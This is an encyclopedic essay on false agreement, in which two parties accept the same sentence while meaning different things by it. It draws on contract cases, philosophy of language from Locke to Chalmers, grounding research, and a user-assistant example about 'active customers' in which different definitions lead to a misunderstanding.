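# Mistaken definitions and false agreement between people and language models

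## Agreeing on a sentence while meaning different things by it

False agreement is a misunderstanding in which two parties accept the same sentence and consider the matter settled, but mean different things by one of its words. Courts have long dealt with it because people who sign the same contract sometimes have different goods in mind. Philosophers have tried to define it, and psychologists have studied the checks that speakers usually use to avoid it. The problem now also arises with language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because users and assistants do a lot of work together using ordinary words that neither defines.

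### Cotton and chicken

The best-known legal example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 case in the Court of Exchequer. Raffles had agreed to sell the defendants 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships named Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The defendants said they had meant the October ship. Raffles had cotton for them only from the December ship, and he sued when they refused it.

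Raffles met the buyers' defence with a demurrer, an argument that the other side's story fails in law even if it is all true. The judges therefore never heard evidence about what either side had meant. Raffles's counsel, Milward, said that the ship hardly mattered, because the contract named her only so that the bargain would lapse if she sank. He added that a buyer could not use an unspoken intention to contradict a written contract. Chief Baron Pollock compared the case to a sale of wine from a particular estate where two estates have the same name. Mellish, for the buyers, replied that once two ships came to light, evidence could show that each side had meant a different one, in which case there was no *consensus ad idem* (agreement on the same thing) and no binding contract. The judges stopped him there and found for the buyers without giving reasons. A modern digest, *Raffles v Wichelhaus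 and Another*, prints *consensus ad idem* as part of what the court held, but the phrase comes from Mellish's argument.

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (Friendly, 1960), a federal judge in New York had to decide what "chicken" meant in two contracts of May 1957, under which a New York company sold frozen chicken to a Swiss importer. The importer had wanted young birds for broiling and frying, and sued when the larger birds, of 2½ to 3 pounds, turned out to be stewing chicken.

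Since "chicken" by itself was ambiguous, Friendly looked for evidence of its meaning beyond what each party had privately intended. The importer produced a buyer for Swiss cooperatives who said he would understand "chicken" as a broiler, but who in his own dealings wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. A New Jersey processor testified for the seller that chicken is everything except a goose, a duck and a turkey. The Department of Agriculture's grading rules, to which the contract at least indirectly referred, listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. The importer had also offered 33 cents a pound when young birds of that size cost 35 to 37, so the seller could have supplied them only at a loss.

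Friendly dismissed the complaint because the importer had the burden of proving that "chicken" was used in the narrower sense and had not met it. He did not rule that the word always includes stewing birds. In his view, the seller's private belief counted only because it matched a meaning that dictionaries, some traders and market conditions also supported. He left open what the importer had privately intended. He quoted the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs" and not on two minds having the same intention.

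Holmes's formula fits the New York chicken case better than the Liverpool cotton case, where the merchants also used the same words but the court would not hold the buyers to the bargain. The usual way to reconcile the cases is to say that the law goes by the meaning a reasonable outsider would take from the words and the circumstances. An outsider had plenty of evidence about the meaning of "chicken", but nothing before the court in the cotton case favoured one ship named Peerless over the other. When an outsider cannot choose between two meanings, there is no contract to enforce. In both cases the plaintiff's claim depended on its own reading of the contract, and the plaintiff lost.

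### Defining the misunderstanding

A word's meaning, for a speaker on a given occasion, is what the speaker uses it to convey. Philosophers who follow Paul Grice distinguish this "speaker-meaning" from what the word standardly means in a community, and they disagree about how much minds, communities and the world determine each. A definition states a meaning in other words. People use most words without having a definition ready, and someone can recite a good definition and still apply the word differently. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to under a given meaning. The extension of "chicken" included stewing hens for the New York seller but not for the Swiss importer.

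In false agreement, both parties accept the same sentence but understand it differently, and at least one of them would not accept it with the other's meaning. The reverse is a verbal dispute, in which two parties seem to disagree only because they use a word differently.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss (Naess in his English publications) called false agreement "pseudo-agreement". In *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, Naess (2005) describes a person P who tries to convey a proposition to a person Q with a sentence, and Q says "yes" or "certainly", or nods. Even if Q sincerely accepts the proposition he believes P is conveying, P may have meant a different one. Naess had used the same title for a text mimeographed in Oslo in 1948, which is listed in the heading of a journal notice, *Arne Næss. Interpretation and preciseness. II* (online 2014). He also taught the subject to students.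 In *Agreement and Disagreement*, Naess (2005) concedes that most such misunderstandings are so common that they may look trivial, but he still wants the reader to practise avoiding them.

Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, writes that philosophers have so far largely ignored the phenomenon, although Naess did address it. Koch explains more carefully than most what it consists in. Two philosophers might both say "people have free will", one meaning that people can act in ways the laws of nature do not determine, and the other meaning only that people can deliberate and carry out what they decide. On an account Koch adapts from David Chalmers's analysis of verbal disputes, their apparent agreement arises entirely from their different views about what "free will" means. Koch finds this account too strict, because the two might hold the same view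 of what the term standardly means, while one of them believes that this particular conversation is about the other sense and speaks accordingly. Similarly, the merchants in the Peerless case had different ships in mind, and neither had to be mistaken about English for this to happen.

On another account, which Koch takes from Eli Hirsch's work, the test is what a charitable listener would take the speaker to mean. This test fails because a charitable listener prefers the reading on which the speaker says something true. If he knows nothing of the speaker's views, he will interpret "people have free will" in the sense he believes is true, and miss the difference in meaning. Koch also considers and rejects the idea that the parties must be answering different questions. The counterexample is two colleagues who agree to meet "biweekly" when one means twice a week and the other means every other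 week. Both are answering the question of how often to meet.

Koch settles on an account based on speaker-meaning. A utters a sentence to assert one proposition, *p*, but B takes A to have asserted another, *q*. B believes *q* but does not believe *p*, and in the strong version B thinks *p* is false. Koch distinguishes this state of belief from what he calls accord, in which B openly accepts the sentence and A takes B to have accepted *p*. Accord can rest on a misunderstanding even when both people would have accepted both propositions. False agreement further requires that both people openly assent and that at least one of them would not have done so if the other's meaning had been clear.

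### Ten customers

Suppose a company has ten customers. A user remarks to an assistant that most of them are active, and the assistant, which has the records, agrees. By "active" the user means "bought something in the last 30 days". The assistant counts as active anyone who logged in within 90 days. (Whether an assistant means anything at all is disputed; here it is enough that its answers follow this rule.)

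| Customers | Bought in the last 30 days (the user's "active") | Logged in within 90 days (the assistant's "active") | Same classification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | No | Yes | No |
| 8, 9, 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 alike, 4 different |

Seven of the ten customers are active in the assistant's sense, but only three are in the user's. "Most" of ten means at least six, so the sentence is true under the assistant's meaning and false under the user's. This is a false agreement, because the assistant would have rejected the sentence under the user's meaning, given the same records. The user comes away believing that at least six customers bought something this month, even though the records are correct and the assistant misreported none of them.

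A spot check might not help. If the two of them pick one customer at random and each says whether that customer is active, they have a 60 percent chance of giving the same answer, which would reassure them. The chance that they agree on every customer they check falls to one in three with two customers (6/10 × 5/9) and one in six with three.

Suppose the user's sense of "active" covers customers 1 to 3 and the assistant's covers customers 1 to 7. Both would agree that "At least three of our customers are active" is true and that "At least eight are active" is false. They would disagree only when the threshold is between four and seven, as it is for "most". They would also notice no problem in a conversation about only customers 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, because both senses classify those customers the same way. The difference is then harmless, though it may not stay so. If the user asks the assistant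 to send each active customer a voucher, the assistant will send seven vouchers when the user expected three.

Harmless differences in meaning are probably everywhere. In *Notes on Disagreement*, Klein and Kracht illustrate this with a learner of colour words who treats "red" as a range of wavelengths and stretches the range just far enough to include each new example. If one child learns from examples at 630 and 700 nanometres and another from examples at 640 and 680, both will call a light of 650 red. Only the first child will call a light of 690 red, although both learned by the same method and no one misled either of them. Klein and Kracht conclude that people rarely share meanings fully and rarely find out that they don't. Koch is less troubled by such variation because, if it is small, the resulting misunderstandings will usually be small too. He sees more danger when people mistake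 what the conversation is about, because then nothing limits how far apart their meanings can be.

The example also assumes that the user has a definite rule, but real users often have none. Naess allowed for this. He thought of an expression as open to many reasonable interpretations, and of a "precization" as a second expression that allows only some of them. Both "bought in the last 30 days" and "logged in within 90 days" make "active" more precise, in different directions. *Intellectual Origins of the "Depth" Theme in the Philosophy of Arne Naess* (Fox, 1992) reports Naess's observation that a speaker pressed for ever finer distinctions will eventually have to admit to having intended neither alternative. Naess's example was a ship "of 5,000 tons". A ton may be a unit of weight or of volume, and someone who uses the phrase may never have known that there was a choice. Similarly, a user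 who has not thought about customers who log in but don't buy has not decided whether customers 4 to 7 are "active", so the assistant can't have misunderstood what the user meant about them. The assistant's rule then decides the matter, and the user may not learn that it was undecided.

### Why nobody notices

Suppose the same user had looked at the sales figures that morning and said that most of the customers were *not* active. The assistant would have answered that most of them were. Each would have been right by its own definition of "active", so the dispute would have been verbal, and probably short. The user would have asked for names, and their disagreement about customer 4 would have revealed that they were using different rules.

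Klein and Kracht describe two versions of a conversation in which John and Marcus mean different things by "oil." John says that peak oil, the year of greatest world oil production, came in 2006. He means conventional oil, while Marcus counts every kind of liquid fuel. In the first version, Marcus shows John figures in which 2008 is higher than 2006. John explains what he counts, and they both realize that they were using the word differently. In the second, Marcus answers that yes, peak oil certainly did not happen in 2008. This is false by his own definition and figures, but true by John's definition, so John agrees. Marcus keeps his mistake and misses the chance to learn how John uses the word.

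In Koch's account of the asymmetry, people who think they agree go ahead, while people who think they disagree stop and talk, which tends to expose any difference in meaning. In his example, Susan suggests meeting "biweekly", meaning every other week. Fred, who wants to meet twice a week, agrees and books the rooms. They find out when Susan fails to appear. If the misunderstanding had looked like disagreement, Fred would have objected before booking anything. The argument applies when the parties are cooperative and one acts on what the other seems to think, with few other ways to find out what the other thinks. A user who asks an assistant for a figure and then acts on it is often in a similar position.

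Koch's argument is about incentives. He does not claim that false agreements do more harm overall than verbal disputes, which would require knowing how often each occurs and what follows. Chalmers had proposed testing a dispute by forbidding the key term and asking the parties to restate their disagreement without it. Koch thinks similar considerations apply to apparent agreement, so the same test might catch a false one. Without the word "active", the user would have to say that most of the customers bought something this month, which the assistant's records contradict. But people who believe they agree have little reason to try the test.

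### Common ground and grounding

Most conversations do not go wrong like this, and the psychologist Herbert Clark spent much of his career studying why. People in a conversation rely on their common ground, which is what they assume they share, including what their words mean. Some of it comes from belonging to the same community. Two doctors who learn each other's profession, for example, immediately assume they share a medical vocabulary. The rest comes from what the two people have seen, done and said together.

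The dispute in *Frigaliment* was partly about communal common ground. The importer claimed that in the poultry trade "chicken" meant a young bird. The seller was new to the trade in 1957, and under the rule Judge Friendly applied, a trade's usage binds a newcomer only if he knew of it or if it was so widely known that a court could infer that he did. The importer could prove neither. An assistant is also a newcomer to most of the companies whose staff use it. It may have encountered many uses of "active customer" in other people's documents, but it has no record of how this sales team has used the term unless someone provides one.

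Speakers maintain common ground by checking, confirming and correcting until they establish that they have understood each other, a process Clark calls grounding. (Artificial intelligence researchers also use "grounding" to mean tying words to sensory experience.) In *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), Clark and Edward Schaefer divided each contribution to a conversation into two phases. First one person says something, and then both work until the other has given enough evidence of understanding it. Paying attention is weak evidence, a nod or a relevant next remark is stronger, and a paraphrase or word-for-word repetition is stronger still. Clark and Susan Brennan argued in *Grounding in Communication* (1991) that the evidence need only show understanding sufficient for current purposes, so an accountant has to define "active" even though friends chatting about "active" people do not need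 to.

Repeating a word back, unlike repeating a telephone number, is very weak evidence that it was understood correctly. When an assistant answers "yes, most of your customers are active", it is reusing the user's own word, and the user may well take that as a sign of understanding. "Yes, seven of them logged in within the last 90 days" is only slightly longer and would have shown immediately that the two meant different things by "active". In *Frigaliment*, when the seller asked one of its suppliers for "chickens", the supplier asked whether it wanted fowl or frying chickens, and later had the order changed to say "stewing chickens". The seller's secretary, Bauer, testified that he too had asked the importer's go-between what kind of chickens the importer wanted, and was told that any kind would do. His question was a good one, but the go-between did not share the importer's meaning.

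When grounding fails and nobody notices, each side keeps relying on something the other never accepted. Koch, who takes his notion of common ground from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, points out that the actual common ground is smaller than the parties believe after a false agreement, but may be larger after a verbal dispute, since each would have accepted what the other meant. The user with ten customers will treat healthy sales as an agreed fact in later requests.

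### How a language model learns to use a word

A language model learns how words are used from examples in text, rather than from a list of definitions. In the first stage of training, developers have it predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually followed become more probable. To predict well around "active", the model has to learn how the word is used in sales reports, software manuals and writing about volcanoes. It learns these uses together, and the surrounding words then steer it toward one of them. Any dictionary entries in the text are also just text to predict. What the model learns depends on its sample of text, as it does for the child learning "red", and that sample differs from the user's. In a later stage, developers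 train the model on example answers and human ratings. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Many developers now add ratings by other models, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Ratings can teach a model a good deal about which uses of a word readers find natural and helpful, but they don't record which sense of the word a rater had in mind. A rater who reads that most of the customers are active will take "active" in her own sense and rate the answer highly if it looks right to her.

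## Whether a word has a correct meaning apart from what its speakers have in mind

Suppose a rater understands "active" in a sense that nobody else at her company uses. The word may have a different meaning when she uses it, or she may be using the company's word and partly misunderstanding it. In the second case, she and her colleagues are still talking about the same thing, and some of what looks like false agreement is really agreement with someone who is misinformed. Much of the philosophical argument about this choice concerns Tyler Burge's 1979 example of a man who complains to his doctor of arthritis.

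### The patient and his thigh

Burge's argument in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) has three steps. The first describes a rational patient, competent in English, who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition he could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

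Burge then imagines the same patient in a different community. The man has the same bodily history from birth until he reports his fear. He has the same pains, hears and says the same words at the same times, and is just as ready to agree that "arthritis can occur in the thigh". In both versions he picked the word up from casual talk or reading, and nobody corrected him. But in the imagined community, doctors, dictionary-makers and well-informed lay people also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, and this standard use covers the way the patient uses the word about his thigh.

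In the last step, Burge holds that the man in that community does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh, or anywhere else, because it is hard to see how he could have acquired the notion of arthritis. The word he learned applies to a different set of ailments, and he has no other word that means arthritis. So his sentence expresses a different thought, which may well be true, although nothing inside his body has changed. Burge concludes that a person's social environment helps to determine what he thinks. The argument does not depend on the doctor's correction, and Burge remarks that the patient could have died as soon as he spoke, before anyone corrected him.

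The correction helps explain why many readers find the case convincing. If "arthritis" had meant whatever the patient associated with it, he could have told the doctor that the dictionary was irrelevant. Instead, he reacts as if he had been wrong about arthritis, and he can only have been wrong about arthritis if he was talking about arthritis. On Burge's reading, he was using the word with its public meaning while misunderstanding part of that meaning.

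### Water, elms and gold

Four years earlier, Hilary Putnam had reached a similar conclusion about words in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He attacked two assumptions that philosophers had usually held together. The first was that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, one a person could be in whatever else existed. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. If both are true, two people in exactly the same psychological state must use a word for exactly the same things.

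Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that its lakes and seas contain a different liquid in place of H₂O, with a long chemical formula that he abbreviates to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. An Earthman, Oscar, and his counterpart on Twin Earth may be alike in every thought and feeling, yet when they say "water", Oscar is referring to H₂O and his counterpart to XYZ. Their scientists would need about fifty years to discover that the two men had understood the word differently.

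Putnam argues that an English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been making a mistake, though nobody could yet detect it. He is answering the objection that the word then simply meant a clear drinkable liquid, and so covered XYZ too. His argument starts from how people teach such a word. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", presupposing that the stuff in it is the same liquid as most of what the community calls water. Scientists have to discover what makes two samples the same liquid, and that may take a long time.

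Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and he admitted that his concepts of the two were identical. Still, when he said "elm" he referred to elms. He explained this by a "division of linguistic labor". Many people want their wedding rings to be gold, but few can test a ring, and the rest rely on those who can. The community therefore has a way of recognising gold, though most of its members do not. Some words, such as "chair", need no experts. Others depend on cooperation, as a steamship depends on its crew.

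The arthritis case goes further than Twin Earth in one respect. The two Oscars differ because the liquids around them differ, whereas Burge's two communities could contain exactly the same diseases and apply the word "arthritis" to a different range of them. Burge also applies the point directly to thoughts. Putnam had written that meanings "just ain't in the head". A review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this misleading, because on Burge's view the twins' thoughts themselves differ. Meanings are then in the head, but they are determined partly by things outside it.

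Burge and Putnam share a view called externalism, which holds that what a word means depends partly on the world and the speaker's community. Suppose the patient, before anyone has corrected him, says that arthritis is painful, and the doctor says that it is. For an externalist, they have agreed, because both have said that the same joint disease is painful. They agree even though the patient has a false belief about where the disease can occur, just as two people can agree that Oslo is cold when one of them thinks it is in Sweden.

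This answer may make agreement too easy. Suppose a patient says "my arthritis has spread this year", thinking of his thigh. His doctor has just seen a scan of a newly inflamed knee that the patient hasn't noticed, and says yes, it has. On the externalist's account, they agree on something true. But the patient goes home believing that his doctor has confirmed the trouble in his thigh. An externalist would attribute the misunderstanding to a false belief about arthritis rather than a difference in meaning, but the patient is misled just as badly either way.

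It is also unclear how much a speaker can misunderstand and still be using the public word. Someone who thinks arthritis is a kind of pasta, and says it is delicious, has surely not contradicted the doctor. Putnam thought people learn many words along with a "stereotype", a description of what is typical of the kind, but a stereotype can include very little. For molybdenum, it might be only that it is a metal. Many cases fall between the patient and the person who thinks arthritis is pasta, and externalism by itself doesn't determine which of these speakers are still using the public word.

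A community may use a word in more than one sense, which leaves speakers no single meaning to defer to. In *Disputing Definitions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, imagines two men arguing over whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. One means pressure waves and the other means a sensation, and both find their definition in the same dictionary. Yudkowsky calls dictionary editors "historians of usage, not legislators of language". Burge's doctor doesn't face this problem because his dictionary gives only one answer.

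Externalism has nonetheless become close to orthodoxy. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025). Some philosophers still raise objections. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denies that Burge's case shows that every belief ascription depends on the believer's community. Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, distinguishes what speakers try to refer to from what they succeed in referring to, so one can still say that the two Oscars were at least trying to refer to the same thing. One can also doubt that the patient misunderstood the word. If it is a medical finding that arthritis occurs only in joints, he lacked some medical knowledge but understood "arthritis" as well as most people do. He and the doctor would still have agreed, but the case would no longer show that people can use words they partly misunderstand.

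### One definition, or each speaker's own

The doctor could appeal to a dictionary. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks for something stronger, a definition that would be correct whatever people said. Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder. A labourer had killed a servant, and Euthyphro's father tied the labourer up in a ditch, where he died while a messenger was away asking a diviner what to do. The family think it impious for a son to prosecute his father. Euthyphro claims to know exactly what is pious, so Socrates asks him what piety is.

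Euthyphro first says that piety is what he is doing now. Socrates replies that he wants the one idea that makes all pious things pious, not two or three examples, so that he can measure any action against it. Euthyphro then proposes that the pious is what is dear to the gods, but he has already admitted that the gods quarrel, so the same act could be both pious and impious. He changes his definition to what *all* the gods love. When Socrates asks why they love it, he answers that they love it because it is pious. In that case their love cannot be what makes it pious, and Euthyphro has described something that happens to pious things without saying what piety is.

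Socrates wants a standard for a practical reason. People can settle a disagreement about a number by calculating, or about a weight by using scales, but they have no such procedure for disagreements about what is just, so they become enemies. He also sees that agreeing on a general principle may settle little. He says that neither gods nor men would dare to claim that a wrongdoer should go unpunished, but they quarrel over who has done wrong. Everyone in Euthyphro's family could agree that "the unjust must be punished" and still disagree about his father. They may mean different things by "unjust", or mean the same thing and judge the case differently. A shared definition would help to tell which, but Euthyphro never provides one.

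In Book III of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, holds that a person's words directly stand for that person's own ideas and nothing else. His example, like Putnam's, is gold. A child who has noticed only gold's bright yellow colour calls the same colour in a peacock's tail "gold". Someone more observant adds great weight to the idea, another person adds that gold melts, and another that a smith can hammer it into shape. Each uses the word for his own idea, which Locke thinks is all any speaker can do, whereas on Putnam's view the child is mistaken about gold.

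Locke also warns of something very close to false agreement. He says people secretly suppose that their words also mark the ideas in other people's minds, but "stand not usually to examine" whether the ideas are the same. They think it enough to use a word in what they imagine is its common meaning. They also suppose that their words stand for things as they really are. Locke calls this a perversion of language, but Putnam's account of "water" depends on speakers supposing it.

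If meaning follows the speaker's own definition, the patient and the doctor have not agreed that arthritis is painful. The doctor has said that inflamed joints hurt, and the patient has said that a looser collection of aches does. Since each would accept what the other meant, this isn't false agreement in the strict sense. Agreeing on "My arthritis has spread" is false agreement, because the patient knows nothing about his knee and would not have accepted the sentence in the doctor's sense. This view sensibly separates the two conversations and finds false agreement in the one that could harm the patient.

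Locke's view makes agreement very rare. *Locke's Second 'Secret Reference'* (2013) describes meaning on his analysis as "ineluctably private, subjective, personal". If every difference in people's ideas of arthritis is a difference in what they mean by the word, hardly any two people have ever agreed about arthritis, and a doctor who learns something new about the disease is no longer talking about the same thing. Locke can still give the patient a reason to change how he talks. He grants that common use ties sounds to ideas by tacit consent, and that a man who ignores it "does not speak properly". Even the emperor Augustus admitted that he could not make a new Latin word. But the patient also concludes that he was wrong about his thigh, and on Locke's account what he originally said about it may have been true.

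### What the occasion settles

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a word could function without a single definition, public or private. *Family Games* (Sandis, 2021) quotes a passage of the *Philosophical Investigations* in which he considers board games, card games, ball games and athletic games. He tells the reader not to assume that they must have something in common, but to "look and see". He found overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and gait that recur among members of a family without any one feature being common to them all.

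Two people can therefore both know what a game is without having definitions to compare. To find out whether they agree, we have to see what they go on to call a game. But resemblances are easy to find. War resembles chess in several ways, and the comparison with families doesn't determine whether war is a game, so Socrates still lacks the standard he wanted. Wittgenstein didn't claim that all words work like this. McGinn, in *Against Family Resemblance*, notes that besides games, Wittgenstein's only examples are numbers and language itself. "Arthritis", which has a short dictionary definition, doesn't obviously belong with them.

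Charles Travis went further and argued that even a word everyone understands can contribute different things to what people say on different occasions. In his best-known example, Pia paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. When she then says "the leaves are green now", what she says is true. Later a botanist calls, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia says that the leaves on her tree are green, and this time what she says is false, even though neither the leaves nor the English language has changed since her first remark.

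"Arthritis is painful" can vary in a similar way. Said in sympathy, it may be true enough even if some people with inflamed joints feel no pain, but it would then be false as a rule for deciding who has the disease. So for a contextualist, whether the patient and doctor agreed depends on what they were doing. They agreed if they were commiserating, since it then made no difference where arthritis can occur, but not if they were deciding which of the patient's aches to treat as arthritis.

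This is a plausible description of how people talk, but the patient and the doctor may understand the occasion differently. The patient may think they are discussing his thigh while the doctor is making conversation. If the situation fixes the meaning regardless of what either of them thinks, contextualism becomes a kind of externalism. If each person's understanding of the situation fixes it, meaning is private again, as it was for Locke. Koch's colleagues who agreed to meet "biweekly" show that people can know both senses of a word and still misjudge which one fits the conversation. A rival explanation of the maple is that "green" means the same throughout and Pia tells the botanist something true but misleading. That would give the patient and the doctor a stable content to agree on, but its defenders would have to say whether painted leaves are *really* green when nobody has a purpose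 in asking.

Donald Davidson, who was interested in how people understand each other when dictionary meanings don't help, reached the most radical conclusion. The title of his paper *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* comes from Sheridan's character Mrs Malaprop, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her hearers understand her because the phrase is absurd in standard English and sounds like the one she means.

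Davidson explains this by distinguishing a prior theory from a passing theory. By a "theory" he means a systematic description of what the hearer can do, not something the hearer consciously knows. A hearer's prior theory is how he is prepared in advance to interpret a speaker, and his passing theory is how he does interpret a particular utterance. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer is prepared for, and her passing theory is the one she intends him to use. They understand each other when their passing theories match. Their prior theories can differ, as they do when someone first meets Mrs Malaprop. But a passing theory fits one speaker on one occasion, so nobody could have learned it beforehand as a set of conventions. Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is the shared, learned structure that many philosophers and linguists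 have supposed it to be.

Davidson holds that a speaker can give a word a new meaning only if he believes that the hearer has enough clues to work it out. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty claims to mean "a nice knockdown argument" by "glory". Davidson says Humpty Dumpty can't mean that, because he knows that Alice has no way of working it out.

For Davidson, then, the patient and the doctor understand each other to the extent that their passing theories match. When the patient says that he has arthritis in his thigh, the doctor can work out from the odd sentence how the patient is using the word, as he would with Mrs Malaprop. But "Arthritis is painful" makes sense on the doctor's prior theory, so he has no reason to revise it, and the mismatch remains. Davidson's account therefore explains both how hearers recover from a wrong word and why false agreement is hard to catch.

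Davidson's view is weakest on the patient's mistake. Davidson grants that people get words wrong by the standard of a dictionary or a panel of experts, but he finds such errors philosophically uninteresting. The patient has good reason to care about his error, since he wants to know whether his thigh has the condition that doctors treat under that name. The philosopher Michael Dummett raised a more technical objection. Davidson had argued for years that a theory giving the truth conditions of every sentence in a speaker's language would be enough to interpret the speaker, and Dummett replied that this programme would fail if the argument about malapropisms succeeded. Lepore and Ludwig, reviewing the exchange, observe that the two men often seemed to be at cross-purposes, and that it was unclear whether they seriously disagreed in the end.

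### Barring the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers offers a way to make progress without first deciding what meaning is. He takes up a puzzle from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left.

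Chalmers then supposes that both disputants defer to their community's meaning of "go round", as Burge's patient defers to the doctor. An externalist will say that they now mean the same thing, so one denies exactly what the other asserts. Chalmers thinks the dispute is still just as pointless. He therefore counts a dispute as "broadly verbal" if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means, whether or not the parties express different propositions. He adds in one sentence that agreement can be merely verbal too.

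That sentence allows an externalist and a follower of Locke to describe the patient in the same way. They can ask whether his "yes" depends on the difference between his definition of "arthritis" and the public one, without settling whether he has his own meaning for the word or a false belief about its public meaning. His "yes" to "arthritis is painful" doesn't depend on that difference, but his "yes" to "my arthritis has spread this year" does.

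In Chalmers's test, the method of elimination, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal. People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about once they give up the word "planet".

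To test an agreement with this method, each party restates what they have just agreed without using the word, then considers whether they accept the other's restatement. The patient would have to say something like "the trouble I have in my hands has got into my leg", and the doctor would object at once. It can help to replace the word with two new ones, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Let arthritis₁ be inflammation of the joints and arthritis₂ the wider group of ailments. Both men can accept that arthritis₁ and arthritis₂ are each painful, so their first exchange didn't depend on the difference. The patient thinks that only his arthritis₂ has spread, but the doctor's scan shows arthritis₁ in the knee.

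A disagreement that comes to light in this way is good evidence that the agreement was false. Finding no disagreement is weaker evidence that the agreement was real, because the parties may also understand the replacement words differently, as they might with "inflammation". Chalmers would bar those words too and repeat the procedure. He is aware of the difficulty, since one of the criteria he discusses for a verbal dispute works only if the parties' agreement on everything else is not itself merely verbal. In some cases, such as the contracts and laws Chalmers mentions, people can't simply drop the word. The two companies in *Frigaliment* could have agreed on the age and weight of every bird, and the judge would still have had to decide whether the seller had delivered "chicken".

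Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) had given similar advice three years earlier. It is named after a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. The two men arguing about whether the falling tree makes a sound stop using the word "sound". One then says that the fall produces acoustic vibrations and the other says that it produces no auditory experience, so they have nothing left to argue about. Yudkowsky advises describing what one expects to observe, and the mechanisms behind it, without substituting a new label.

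Yudkowsky also applies the rule directly to agreement, which Chalmers barely does. He suggests that if a group of futurists were asked whether artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate each other on agreeing. If they then had to describe what they expect to see without using that term or words like "computers" and "think", their descriptions might conflict sharply. The proportion is a guess, and Yudkowsky reports no such experiment.

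The two methods differ most over when to stop replacing words. Yudkowsky is willing to continue whenever a word causes trouble. Speakers can replace "wave" with the wave equation, and "auditory experience" with a description of a kind of sensory processing in the brain. Chalmers thinks that some words can't be replaced this way. Two people may agree on every other fact about an action and still disagree about whether anyone ought to do it. Without "ought", "right" and all the related terms, they can't state their disagreement, but that doesn't show that they agree. Chalmers says the same of "conscious" and, more tentatively, of "exists", and calls such concepts bedrock. Someone who believes that experience is more than processing will say that Yudkowsky's replacement for "auditory experience" describes something else. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against those who think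 that concepts form a web in which none is bedrock.

Bedrock words also limit the test for agreement. If two people both say that mice are conscious, and neither can put it another way, their failure to find a difference is very little evidence that they agree. Even the sentence about arthritis contains a bedrock word, "painful". The patient and the doctor can replace "arthritis" with a description of swollen joints, but for "painful" they can probably say only that it hurts.

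## Whether a chatbot's words carry their ordinary meaning

The patient and the doctor may mean slightly different things by "painful", but nobody doubts that each means something, whereas people do doubt that a chatbot's words mean anything. Suppose a user asks Anthropic's Claude what the capital of Spain is, and Claude answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain." In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) ask whether this reply is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and therefore true, or only a string of letters that looks like one. If it is only a string of letters, the user has nothing to agree with, so even false agreement is impossible.

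### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

Grice held that speaker-meaning, as opposed to what a sentence means in general, depends entirely on the speaker's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a man stopped in his car at an intersection at night when an oncoming driver flashes her headlights at him. She intends him to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to treat her intention as part of his reason for believing it. The last condition excludes Herod, who showed Salome the head of John the Baptist. Herod wanted her to believe that John was dead, but the head itself was supposed to be her reason, so he did not *mean* that John was dead.

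What a sentence means can differ from what the speaker means by it. In one of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text intended for his child, which reads "Don't forget the test at 4pm". A nurse who then tests a patient at four has understood the sentence correctly, although the doctor meant something else.

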